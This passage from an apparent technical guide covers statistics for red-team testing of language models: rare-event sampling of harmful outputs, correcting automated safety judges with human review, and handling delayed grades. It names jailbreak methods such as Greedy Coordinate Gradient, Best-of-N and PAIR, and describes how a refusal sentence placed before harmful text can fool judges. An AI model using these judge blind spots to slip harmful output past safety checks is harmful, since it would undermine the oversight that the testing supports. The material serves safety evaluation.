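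Even a precise estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk of the request. A team can forecast the worst case from estimates for many prompts. If a fraction F of prompts have a probability of harm below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new prompts will include at least one that does. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the rewordings, and the formula's forecasts were accurate for the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups included rewordings of the same requests, and the result is only weak evidence that the forecasts would be accurate for new kinds of request.

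### Splitting promising responses partway through

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid building an altered model. Their method generates many responses in parallel from the original model and pauses at checkpoints to redistribute its effort:

1. Start N responses, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. At each checkpoint, group the partial responses by how likely they seem to become harmful.
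3. Copy or drop responses at random so that each group has about the same number, and divide the group's total weight equally among its members.
4. Continue to the next checkpoint. At the end, add up the weights of the harmful responses.

If 5 of 100 partial responses look dangerous, for example, the method might continue 50 copies of those, each with a weight of 0.001, and 50 of the others, each with a weight of 0.019. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is useless, but a bad grouping increases the variance. On a story-writing task with a toxic-output probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the judge's score of the partial text was 0.38 times as efficient, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. With 14,336 samples per estimate, even the best version had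 a standard deviation 1.6 times the true probability.

Liu, Didier and colleagues also compared their method with Angell and colleagues' method on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,024 samples per estimate and averaged five estimates.

| Category | Reference probability | Error, importance sampling | Error, weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% |
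| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

The weighted ensemble did better in every row, but these probabilities are not very small. The binomial formula gives typical errors of about 7%, 6% and 22% for ordinary sampling with the same budget, so neither method was clearly worth using here. In the first two categories, the altered model produced harmful responses less often than the original, which suggests that the importance sampler was poorly tuned. The comparison therefore does not invalidate the savings that Angell and colleagues measured on their own task.

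A clearer advantage of the weighted ensemble is that its samples remain useful if the team changes its definition of harm. When Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, estimates from the reused importance samples were off by up to 61%, while those from the versions of their own method that used the model's internal representations stayed within 3%.

### Variance within prompts and between them

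Importance sampling and the weighted ensemble reduce generation noise, the variance W among responses to the same prompt. Stratum allocation deals with differences among prompts. If a rare-event method makes each response worth g ordinary ones, and the team draws m responses to each of N prompts in one arm of a stratum, the estimated rate has variance

(B + W/(gm))/N,

where B is the variance between prompts. The best number of prompts in each stratum is then proportional to its target weight times √(B + W/(gm)), multiplied by its severity if the team uses severity weights.

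The gain from the combination depends on where the harm comes from. Every row below has an overall rate of 1 in 10,000, one response per prompt and g = 15.

| Source of the harm | Share of variance between prompts | Reduction in total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 1 time in 10,000 | 0% | 15-fold |
| 1 prompt in 1,000 succeeds 10% of the time | 10% | 6-fold |
| 1 prompt in 5,000 succeeds half the time | 50% | 1.9-fold |

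The large effects of rewording suggest that real tests often resemble the lower rows, where finding the dangerous prompts matters more than measuring each one precisely. A team could check a risk classifier against rare-event estimates for a sample of prompts, then use the classifier to define the strata.

A team's access to the model determines which of these methods it can use. The methods from Angell et al. and Yang et al. require the model's weights. The weighted ensemble requires pausing and resuming partial responses, and its best versions also read the model's internal representations. An outside red team that can only send prompts and read responses is limited to ordinary sampling, but it can still stratify.

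Stratifying could help such a team greatly. Suppose that, for the last row of the table, a classifier placed all the dangerous prompts in a stratum with 1% of the traffic. Putting every run there would cut the variance about 100-fold, but the test would then rely entirely on the classifier having caught every dangerous prompt. If the team instead used half of 10,000 runs on the other 99% of the traffic and found nothing, the upper limit on the rate of harm there would be about 0.06%, six times the rate it was trying to measure.

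## When judges misgrade responses

The formulas so far treat every grade as correct. In most red-team tests an automated judge assigns the grades, and it will miss some harmful responses and flag some harmless ones. Its sensitivity, t, is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If a stratum's true harmful-output rate is p, the judge reports a rate of

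q = tp + f(1 − p).

Extra runs bring the estimate closer to q, which can be far from p. A team can correct for the difference by having people regrade a random sample of the responses, but human time then becomes a large part of the cost.

### What judge errors do to the measured effect

Rearranging the formula gives q = f + (t − f)p. When t and f are the same in both arms, the leading f cancels in the difference between arms, and the measured effect is the true effect times t − f, a factor known as Youden's J. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, J is 0.85, so the true effect of −0.20 on reworded requests appears as −0.17. A team that knows J can recover the true effect by dividing the measured effect by J. Misgrading distorts relative reductions more, because false positives inflate the rates in both arms. The mitigation halves the rate on plain requests,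 from 0.02 to 0.01, but the measured rates are 0.067 and 0.0585, a reduction of only 13%.

A mitigation can also change how the model writes, which may change the judge's error rates. Suppose safety training leads the model to answer reworded requests with long explanations of the dangers, and the judge mistakes these for compliance more often than other refusals. Its false-positive rate rises from 0.05 to 0.15, while its sensitivity stays at 0.9. If the true compliance rate falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the measured rate falls from 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.305 to 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.225. The measured effect is then −0.08, although the true effect is −0.20.

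With subscript 1 for the mitigated arm and 0 for the other, the measured effect is

q₁ − q₀ = (t₀ − f₀)(p₁ − p₀) + (f₁ − f₀)(1 − p₁) + (t₁ − t₀)p₁.

The middle term distorts the estimate most when harm is rare, because 1 − p₁ is then close to 1. On plain requests, a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 5.9% would hide the whole effect. If the rate rose to 15% in every stratum, the average effect would appear as +0.042 instead of −0.062, making a helpful mitigation look harmful.

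A drop in the judge's sensitivity instead makes the mitigation look more effective than it is. Suppose a mitigation only makes the model write a refusal sentence before the harmful text, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as a result. The true rate on reworded requests stays at 0.30, but the measured rate falls from 0.305 to 0.215.

### Budget drawn to the judge's mistakes

An allocation rule that relies on judge grades also assigns runs to the wrong strata. Without the mitigation, plain requests have a true rate of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The judge's rate of 0.067 raises the apparent standard deviation to 0.25. Nearly three quarters of the flagged responses in that cell are harmless, so the rule assigns runs to this stratum mainly because of the judge's errors.

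If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 in both arms, Neyman's formula gives plain requests 58% of the runs instead of 41%, and reworded requests 34% instead of 47%. That division is ideal for estimating how often the judge flags responses. But if people graded all the responses, the estimate's variance would be about 12% higher than under the best division for human grades. Once enough human grades are available, the rule should therefore use standard deviations estimated from them.

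### A human audit of flagged responses

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March, checked automated judges against people on red-team data. They drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and sent them to four open models: Gemma 3 in two sizes (1 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. They used five kinds of attack:

- direct prompting, with repeated sampling;
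- Greedy Coordinate Gradient;
- a variant of it that also learns from a judge's scores;
- Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the characters of a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions;
- PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt.

A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people labelled only those it had flagged. They rated each one from 1 to 5 for compliance with the request, whether or not the instructions would have worked. Responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers then compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges.

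The paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports 6,642 labelled samples in some places and 6,442 in another, and mentions both four and five attacks. It also describes 1,437 harmful samples as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The two counts add up to 6,642, so the percentages are probably swapped. If so, people considered only 22% of the flagged responses harmful.

On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many judges did little better than chance (50%). The HarmBench project's classifier was right 45% of the time on direct prompts to Llama and up to 58% on those to the larger Gemma. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict didn't help much. Neither did averaging several judges, because they tended to fail on the same responses. Best-of-N tries thousands of versions of a prompt, which gives the judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. On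 the small Gemma model, it had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

These results concern false alarms. They can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it judged safe. The screening removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge should grade correctly, so accuracy on all responses could be much higher than 50%. Schwinn and colleagues didn't test defences, so their data can't show how a mitigation changes a judge's errors.

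One correction multiplies an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. This removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful responses the judge missed. Precision also depends on how common harm is. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 has a precision of 89% on reworded requests without the mitigation but only 27% on plain ones. A team therefore can't measure precision in one stratum or arm and apply it to another.

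### Measuring missed harm as well

To measure a judge's sensitivity, people have to label responses regardless of the judge's verdict. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) used 596 HarmBench responses that three people had each labeled this way. By majority vote, about 45% were harmful. In the next table, recall means sensitivity, and the last two columns are calculated from Gao's figures.

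| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Share judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.16 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.13 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.01 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.01 | 3% |

The same responses have a harmful-output rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. The classifier, which its developers trained for this task, flags too much, while the three general chat models miss between a third and nearly all of the harm. A correction for precision would make the two Qwen estimates even worse. These chat models are small, and Gao used a single untuned grading prompt. Newer judges can do far better. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human labeller had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on 185 responses. (Kappa measures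 agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

A judge may agree with people about one system's responses but not another's. In *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests long conversational attacks, the kappa between people and the judge Llama Guard was 0.83 for responses from Llama 3.1 8B but 0.12 for those from Qwen3-8B. Kappa also depends on how common harmful responses are, so judge error may not explain the whole gap. The direction of the errors also matters. Chang and colleagues audited the judge in their jailbreak study and found that it had labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals.

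Experiments that leave the harmful text unchanged isolate the influence of style. Gao put one refusal sentence in front of responses that each judge had correctly flagged. This reversed 39% to 88% of the chat models' verdicts but only 0.4% of the classifier's. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added nine kinds of text to 600 replies and found that most of their eight judges barely moved, though some had specific blind spots. Telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone made the most effective addition about ten times less effective. A team can run the same check on the phrases its mitigation introduces. (Attackers can also exploit such blind spots on purpose, which a later section covers.)

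### Correcting the judge with a random sample

The remedy is to let the judge grade every run and have people regrade a random subset. In one cell, let N be the number of runs and n the number that people regrade. Let G be the judge's grade and H the human grade, which for now counts as correct. The corrected estimate is

p̂ = (average of G over all N runs) + (average of H − G over the n regraded runs).

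Because people regrade a random sample of the cell, the average error in that sample is an unbiased estimate of the judge's average error over the whole cell. Adding this estimate to the judge's average for the cell removes the judge's bias, even if nobody knows t or f. The team repeats the calculation in every stratum and arm, then combines the results with the target weights.

Suppose that each arm has 1,000 runs of reworded requests and that people regrade 200 of them. The expected results are as follows.

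| | Without the mitigation | With the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate | 0.305 | 0.225 |
| Missed harm among 200 regraded | 6 | 2 |
| False alarms among 200 regraded | 7 | 27 |
| Mean correction | −0.005 | −0.125 |
| Corrected rate | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The corrected effect is −0.20, which is the correct value. The machine-learning literature calls this method prediction-powered inference, and survey statisticians have long used the same idea. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) prove in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* that the method is unbiased in a randomized trial with separate strata in each arm.

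Let s_H be the standard deviation of the human grade and s_E that of the judge's error, H − G. The variance of the corrected rate is

s_H²/N + s_E²(1/n − 1/N).

The first term is the variance the team would have if people graded every run. The second is the variance added by checking only n runs. With the mitigation, s_E² is 0.129 and s_H² is 0.09, so the judge's errors vary more than the outcome does. As a result, the corrected rate has a larger standard error (0.025) than the 200 human grades alone (0.021).

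A refinement known as PPI++ fixes this by giving the judge less influence when its grades are poor. It estimates the rate as

(average of H over n) + λ × [(average of G over N) − (average of G over n)].

Setting λ to 1 gives the mean correction, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. The best λ is the covariance of H and G divided by the variance of G. It is 0.84 without the mitigation and 0.39 with it. The next table compares the methods when the two arms use different prompts.

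| Method | Expected effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 runs per arm | −0.08 | 0.020 |
| People alone, 200 runs per arm | −0.20 | 0.039 |
| Judge with mean correction | −0.20 | 0.033 |
| Judge with the best λ | −0.20 | 0.028 |
| People grade all 1,000 runs per arm | −0.20 | 0.017 |

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, inverts the misclassification formula: p̂ = (q̂ − f̂)/(t̂ − f̂). A team can save human labels by estimating t and f once and reusing them. But if it used the unmitigated arm's estimates for both arms in the example, the corrected effect would be −0.08/0.85, or −0.094, less than half the true size.

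*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which sharing a correction between models made the estimate much worse. On biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another, but the judge was much worse at grading the better model. The judge's raw grades put the difference at −12.7 points, and the shared Rogan–Gladen correction moved it to −33.0, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. PPI++ with separate labels for each model gave +14.9 points, which has the right sign, but its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, still missed the true value. Measuring a mitigation's effect this way therefore requires human labels from the mitigated arm.

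Even with accurate calibration in each arm, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than the prediction-powered correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the prediction-powered correction has strictly smaller variance in large samples.

### How many responses people should review

With the best λ, a cell's variance takes a simple form. Let ρ be the correlation between H and G in the cell. The variance is

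s_H² [ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n].

More runs reduce the part of the variance that the judge can explain, and more reviews reduce the rest. Let c_r be the cost of generating and automatically grading a run, and c_h the cost of a human review. Counting the reduction in variance per dollar, as for runs of unequal cost, gives

N proportional to w s_H ρ/√c_r and n proportional to w s_H √(1 − ρ²)/√c_h,

where w is the target weight. The quantity s_H √(1 − ρ²) is the standard deviation of the judge's error after tuning. Dividing n by N gives the share of a cell's runs that people should review:

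n/N = √[ (c_r/c_h) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ² ], up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose a review costs 25 times as much as a run, and in every stratum the judge's false-positive rate is 0.05 without the mitigation and 0.15 with it.

| Stratum | ρ² without / with | Share to review without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.23 / 0.04 | 37% / 96% |
| Reworded | 0.72 / 0.29 | 13% / 31% |
| Multi-turn | 0.70 / 0.56 | 13% / 18% |

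Plain requests get about a quarter of the runs but half of the human reviews, because harmful responses to them are so rare that the judge's false alarms far outnumber its correct detections. For the same money, this design has about 26% less variance than having people grade every run.

Mozer and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for allocating a fixed number of human reviews among existing responses. The number of reviews in each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of the judge's error there. If a stratum has too few responses, the team caps its share, as it does when a stratum runs out of prompts.

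An LLM judge can replace only some human reviews. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that if people alone would need to grade n* responses, a study with a judge still needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) human reviews, where ρ² measures how closely the judge's grades track human grades. With n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, a study needs 100 reviews if the judge grades 400 responses, 65 if it grades 2,000, and never fewer than 60. Kim also finds that varying the review rate between two strata saves up to 12.9% of reviews when the judge is far better in one of them (ρ² of 0.8 and 0.1), but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

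### Using the verdict to choose what to review

People can review different shares of the flagged and unflagged responses. Mozer and colleagues point out that a team can form strata after the judge has graded everything, and form them differently in each arm. In the mitigated plain cell, the judge flags 16% of responses. About 5.7% of the flagged responses are harmful, compared with 0.12% of the rest. Neyman's rule assigns 56% of the reviews to the flagged group, which cuts the variance from reviewing only a sample by about 55% for the same number of reviews. A judge whose grades correlate only weakly with human ones can still be useful for sorting responses into strata.

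The unflagged group needs reviews too, or the estimate will leave out harm that the judge missed. With 500 reviews in this cell, about 221 would go to unflagged responses, and there is a 77% chance that none of those would be harmful. A single harmful one would raise the estimated rate by 0.004, over a third of the true rate. Using a small pilot to learn how to split reviews between the two groups would therefore be risky.

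*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested such choices by hiding the human labels in four existing datasets and revealing only those that each method selected. The baseline sorted responses into ten strata by the judge's score, reviewed the same share of each and took the weighted average of the human grades. Adding the best fixed score-based correction reduced the squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%, because the strata already captured much of the judge's information.

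Unequal allocation sometimes helped more, but it increased the error when the judge was confident about responses on which human grades varied. For 17 of 19 question-answering systems, an allocation learned from a pilot, with safeguards against extreme shares, beat one based only on scores, but it did so in only one of eight comparisons on preference data. The ordinary 95% intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend their baseline as a starting point, and it suits a red team that has not tested its judge on the new mitigation.

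### Deciding run by run

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, published in June 2025, let the chance of a human review vary from one response to the next. If π is that chance, each run gets the corrected grade

G + (H − G)/π if a person reviews it, and G otherwise.

The corrected grade has expected value H, so a team can use it in place of Y in the unbiased scores for adaptive sampling. But it is noisy. For example, if a response has a π = 0.2 chance of human review and the reviewer catches a false alarm, its corrected grade is 1 − 5 = −4. The best π for a response is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 1.

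With yes/no grades, the possible savings are limited. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, even a team that knew which grades were wrong would have to review those 10%. In practice, the team has to predict the errors from the judge's stated confidence or an initial sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 200 fully labelled examples for this in some of their experiments. Their method needed about 40% of the usual budget to compare two chatbots, but the expensive grader was another language model, and the settings came from earlier comparisons. On a dataset with human labels, the gains were smaller, and varying π was little better than using the best fixed review rate.

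Several papers extended this work in 2026:

- Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, choose which of several judges to query for each response, then set the chance of human review from the error that is likely to remain. Their intervals are valid in large samples if that chance never gets too close to zero.
- Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, fix the number of queries to each judge in advance. Their method relies mainly on cheap judges when the budget is small and adds better ones as it grows.
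- *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) derives sampling rules for the error that remains after a cheap prediction, instead of the outcome itself.
- *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers rankings in which earlier results determine which models people compare next. It notes that most related methods assume a fixed sampling scheme.

### Judges with bounded errors

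When human labels are very scarce, a team may accept a little bias to reduce variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates p, t and f together by maximum likelihood but restricts t and f to ranges learned from the human labels. These ranges are 75% credible intervals, which narrow as labels accumulate. On a set of unsafe model responses, the method reduced squared error by about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version with separate ranges for each stratum of judge confidence reduced it by over 30% when labels were scarcest.

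If the ranges exclude the true error rates, the estimate is biased, and collecting more data without changing the ranges will not remove the bias. An error in the range for f affects the estimate (1 − p)/p times as much as an equal error in the range for t, or 49 times as much when p = 0.02. In a mitigation test, the team should learn the ranges separately in each arm. Small biases may still differ between arms, so this method is better suited to an early, rough estimate than to a final one.

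### When human graders disagree

All these corrections estimate the grade a human would give, so the corrected estimate includes any mistakes people make. Human error can also vary with the style of the response, as Gao found when two people independently checked 80 responses that had fooled the judges. They agreed on 75. In two of the five disagreements, the refusal sentence at the start of the response had misled one of them, as it had the judges.

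How much human labellers agree depends heavily on which responses they label. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three people labelled 100 responses with near-perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.97), which the paper takes as a sign that the cases were well defined. Borderline responses are harder to label, and some disagreement about them comes from different views of what counts as harmful. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses the distribution of human labels as the target, instead of assuming that every item has one true label.

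A red team can do the same by defining a response's harm as the share of qualified graders who would call it harmful. One grader chosen at random then gives an unbiased estimate of that share. A majority vote doesn't, because if 30% of graders would call a response harmful, the majority of a random three will do so only 22% of the time. The team therefore has to choose the grading rule before it sees the results, as it does with the target weights.

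Under the share definition, a second grade on the same response works like a second run of the same prompt, so a fixed number of reviews gives the most precise estimate when each response has one grader. It is still useful to have two or more graders review a small set of responses, because this shows how much graders differ.

Differences between graders can also look like an effect of the mitigation. Suppose strict graders call 4 percentage points more responses harmful than lenient ones do. If the strict graders review three quarters of the mitigated sample and a quarter of the unmitigated sample, the estimated effect shifts by +2 percentage points. Each grader should review a random mix from both arms, without knowing which arm a response came from.

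## When grades arrive late

Suppose experts need two days to grade a pair of responses. With the 600-pair budget from the earlier example, a team that waited for each grade before choosing the next prompt would need 1,200 days. If it sent 200 pairs a day without waiting, it would have sent 400 before the first grade came back. Run-by-run adaptation works only when grading is almost instant. Otherwise the team must choose new runs while earlier ones are still ungraded, and how much harm this does depends mainly on whether grades that arrive late differ from those that arrive early.

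### Runs sent but not yet graded

Several of the allocation rules above send the next run to the stratum where it would lower the variance most. Each run in a stratum makes the next one there less useful for lowering the variance. If the software counts only graded runs, it doesn't account for this while grades are pending, so it keeps choosing the same stratum.

Suppose a greedy rule knows the true variances in the three-stratum example, has 30 graded pairs in each stratum, and must place 200 more before another verdict arrives. It sends all 200 to reworded requests, and the resulting variance is about twice what the same 290 pairs would give if divided well. This can be avoided by counting each run toward its stratum's total when the team sends it, while using only graded runs to estimate the variances. The rule then ends up with the ideal division of 119 plain, 137 reworded and 34 multi-turn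 pairs.

*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for bandit problems, in which a learner tries several options to find the best one. A standard rule that always tries the most promising option can incur a loss proportional to the delay times the number of options. If the learner instead rotates evenly among the options still in contention, the loss from a fixed delay does not grow with the number of options.

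### Delay unrelated to the verdict

If a verdict is late because a reviewer is on holiday, the graded runs are still a random sample of the runs sent, so the observed rates are correct on average. The allocation rule has less data.

Results in clinical trials routinely arrive late. *Group Efficient Randomized-Adaptive Designs with Delayed and Missing Responses* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies a two-arm trial that enrols patients in weekly or monthly groups and updates the assignment probabilities between groups. The design keeps its main large-sample properties if very long delays are rare enough and the chance that a result goes missing doesn't depend on the result. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion when delays within each arm are independent of the patients' responses and have a finite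 average.

Late grades can remove the benefit of stopping early. *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of sample size* (2026) cites earlier findings that group sequential trials may lose all their added efficiency once the delay in outcomes exceeds half the recruitment period. By the time the results justify stopping, the trial has already enrolled most of its patients.

A red team can avoid much of this loss because it can delay its prompts. It can send a batch, wait for every verdict, and then revise the allocation. Three batches of 200 pairs, each taking one day to send and two to grade, would take nine days. Li and Simchi-Levi's result on batches suggests that a few revisions should capture most of the gain from adapting.

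### Delay that depends on the verdict

Harmful responses often take longer to grade, because a refusal takes seconds to read while a page of chemistry may need a specialist. Suppose a team sends 1,000 reworded requests to the unmitigated system, where the true rate of harmful responses is 0.30. At the interim look, reviewers have graded half of the harmful responses and 90% of the harmless ones.

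| | Sent | Graded so far |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 300 | 150 |
| Harmless | 700 | 630 |
| Harmful-output rate | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The estimated standard deviation falls from 0.46 to 0.39, so Neyman's rule allocates too few further runs to this cell. If the mitigated arm has the same pattern of delay, its observed rate is 0.06 instead of 0.10. If grades in the other strata arrive on time, the share of the budget for reworded prompts drops from 47% to 42%.

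That error in the allocation raises the variance by less than 1%. The effect on the interim estimate is much larger, with an apparent effect of −0.13 instead of −0.20. Late verdicts also make a small pilot more likely to mislead a plug-in rule. At a true harm rate of 0.10, a pilot of 30 runs has a 4% chance of showing no harm when all the verdicts are in, but a 21% chance when half of the harmful verdicts are still outstanding.

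Delay can also make a mitigation appear to work when it has no effect. Suppose a useless mitigation only makes harmful responses harder to assess, and the delays above occur only in its arm. The measured rate of harmful responses is then 0.19 for the mitigated system, against 0.30 for the unmitigated one. Lancewicki and colleagues warn that this bias can raise the estimate for one option and lower it for another, by enough to make the better option look worse.

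Sending more runs under the same conditions does not help. A cautious team can instead calculate the range of harmful-response rates that the missing verdicts allow. In the table, 220 of the unmitigated arm's 1,000 responses are ungraded, so its final rate could be anywhere from 15% (if all 220 are harmless) to 37% (if all are harmful). For the mitigated arm, the range is 5% to 19%. The effect could therefore be anywhere from −32 to +4 percentage points, so the interim data do not establish its sign.

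Lancewicki and colleagues likewise widen their confidence bounds to allow for the bias. They show that when delay is unrelated to the outcome, the extra wait depends on the median delay, because the half of the results that has arrived by then is effectively a random sample. When the two are related, the learner must wait longer, until the missing share of results is small compared with the difference it has to detect. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, gives an algorithm that finds the best option without any reports from it. A mitigation test can't use this algorithm, because estimating the size of an effect requires verdicts from both arms.

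The selection bias disappears once every verdict has arrived. The unbiased scores for adaptive sampling remain valid if the software uses the probabilities and predictions it had when it sent each prompt. Interim intervals should use only fully graded batches.

### Testing against a deadline

A team with a fixed release date may have to report before all the grades arrive. *Covariate Adjusted Response Adaptive Design with Delayed Outcomes* (Ma, Wang and Wei, 2025) derives the best allocation for this situation, with delays that vary by arm and by the subjects' characteristics.

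In their setup, an experiment has T stages, and stage t contains a fraction rₜ of the runs. Let eₜₖ be the share of stratum k's runs in stage t that go to the mitigated arm, and let ρₖ₁(d) be the probability that a verdict in that stratum and arm arrives within d stages. A run from stage t has T − t further stages in which to receive its verdict, so the fraction of the stratum's runs that are both mitigated and graded by the deadline is

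Gₖ₁ = Σₜ rₜ eₜₖ ρₖ₁(T − t).

Define Gₖ₀ in the same way for the unmitigated arm, with 1 − eₜₖ in place of eₜₖ. The part of the efficiency bound that depends on the allocation is then

Σₖ wₖ (sₖ₁²/Gₖ₁ + sₖ₀²/Gₖ₀).

This is the usual variance formula, with the number of graded runs in place of the number sent. If every grade arrives before the deadline, the ordinary Neyman allocation is again optimal.

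Otherwise the best split can change from stage to stage. Suppose there are two stages of equal size and two arms with equal standard deviations s. Verdicts are immediate on the mitigated arm and take exactly one stage on the unmitigated arm. An equal split in both stages wastes every unmitigated run in the second stage, so the graded fractions are 0.50 for the mitigated arm and 0.25 for the unmitigated arm, and the bound is 6s². If the team instead tests only the unmitigated arm in the first stage and only the mitigated arm in the second, both fractions are 0.50 and the bound is 4s². This lowers the variance by a third with the same number of runs in each arm.

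Under that extreme schedule, any change in the system or the prompts between stages would look like an effect of the mitigation. Ma and colleagues assume that outcomes follow the same distribution in every stage, and they use both arms throughout. A red team using paired runs can instead schedule by stratum, sending the prompts that need expert review first and the easily graded ones last.

Ma and colleagues based their simulations on a trial of cash payments to 530 people with HIV in Tanzania, in which viral-load results tended to arrive sooner for people who were paid. For women, they report a variance of 1.62 under the delay-adjusted allocation and 2.95 under Neyman's. But with the standard deviations and four-stage delays the paper lists for women, the formula gives much higher variances for both allocations, and the delay-adjusted one is only about 2% lower. The difference is small in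 this calculation because the two arms have similar patterns of delay, as they probably will in most mitigation tests, where the same reviewers grade both arms.

The team also has to learn the delays as it goes. After three stages, it knows how many verdicts take up to two stages, but nothing about longer delays. Ma and colleagues propose three guesses:

- a conservative one, that no more of the missing verdicts will arrive;
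- an optimistic one, that all of them will arrive after one more stage;
- a neutral one, which moves gradually from the last observed probability toward 1.

The algorithm uses the chosen guess to plan all the remaining stages, carries out only the next one, and then plans again. In the simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% to 96% of the time, whichever of the three guesses the algorithm used.

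### When alarming transcripts go to experts

These intervals rely on the assumption that delay is independent of the outcome among runs in the same stratum and arm. Delay can vary between strata or between arms without violating this assumption. But if a reviewer passes alarming transcripts to a slower expert, the assumption fails, because harmful responses then take longer to grade than harmless ones in the same stratum and arm. The runs graded by the deadline contain too small a share of harmful responses in each cell, and neither the allocation nor the interval formula corrects this.

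The team can correct the estimate if it records what triggered each referral. Suppose only responses flagged by the automated judge from the earlier example (sensitivity 0.9, false-positive rate 0.05) go to experts. In the unmitigated reworded cell, the judge flags 30.5% of responses. Reviewers have graded every unflagged response, but the experts have graded only half of the flagged ones. The raw harmful rate among graded responses is again 0.19. However, 88.5% of the graded flagged responses are harmful, compared with 4.3% of the unflagged ones. Weighting these rates by each group's share of all runs gives 0.305 × 0.885 + 0.695 × 0.043 = 0.30, the correct value.

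This works only if the half the experts have finished is typical of the flagged responses. If they set the most dangerous transcripts aside for a second opinion, the estimate is still too low. Assigning transcripts to experts in random order helps, but the team also has to wait for the hard ones instead of replacing them with easy ones.

### Generating responses while the pilot finishes

Delay also arises before grading, since some responses take much longer to generate than others. The asynchronous version of the two-stage method of Shen and colleagues starts some second-stage runs before the slowest pilot responses finish:

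1. Give every pilot and second-stage request an identity before any run begins, and submit all the pilot requests first.
2. As pilot grades arrive, compute a provisional allocation and use spare machines for the second-stage requests that it calls for.
3. When the pilot is complete, compute the final allocation. If it assigns five runs to a question, keep requests 1 to 5, submit any that are missing, and discard the rest.

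Step 3 keeps requests by their number rather than the order in which they finish. Suppose a team sends eight runs of a prompt with a harmful-output rate of 0.30 and keeps the first five to finish. If refusals always finish before harmful responses, the expected rate among those five is 0.05. Keeping requests by number prevents this bias because the team waits for request 3 even if request 7 has already finished.

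Shen and colleagues measured the added time on real hardware, compared with giving every question the same number of runs.

| Runs per question | Waiting for the whole pilot | Starting early |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +34% | +11% |
| 16 | +16% | +3% |
| 32 | +13% | +5% |
| 64 | +11% | +7% |

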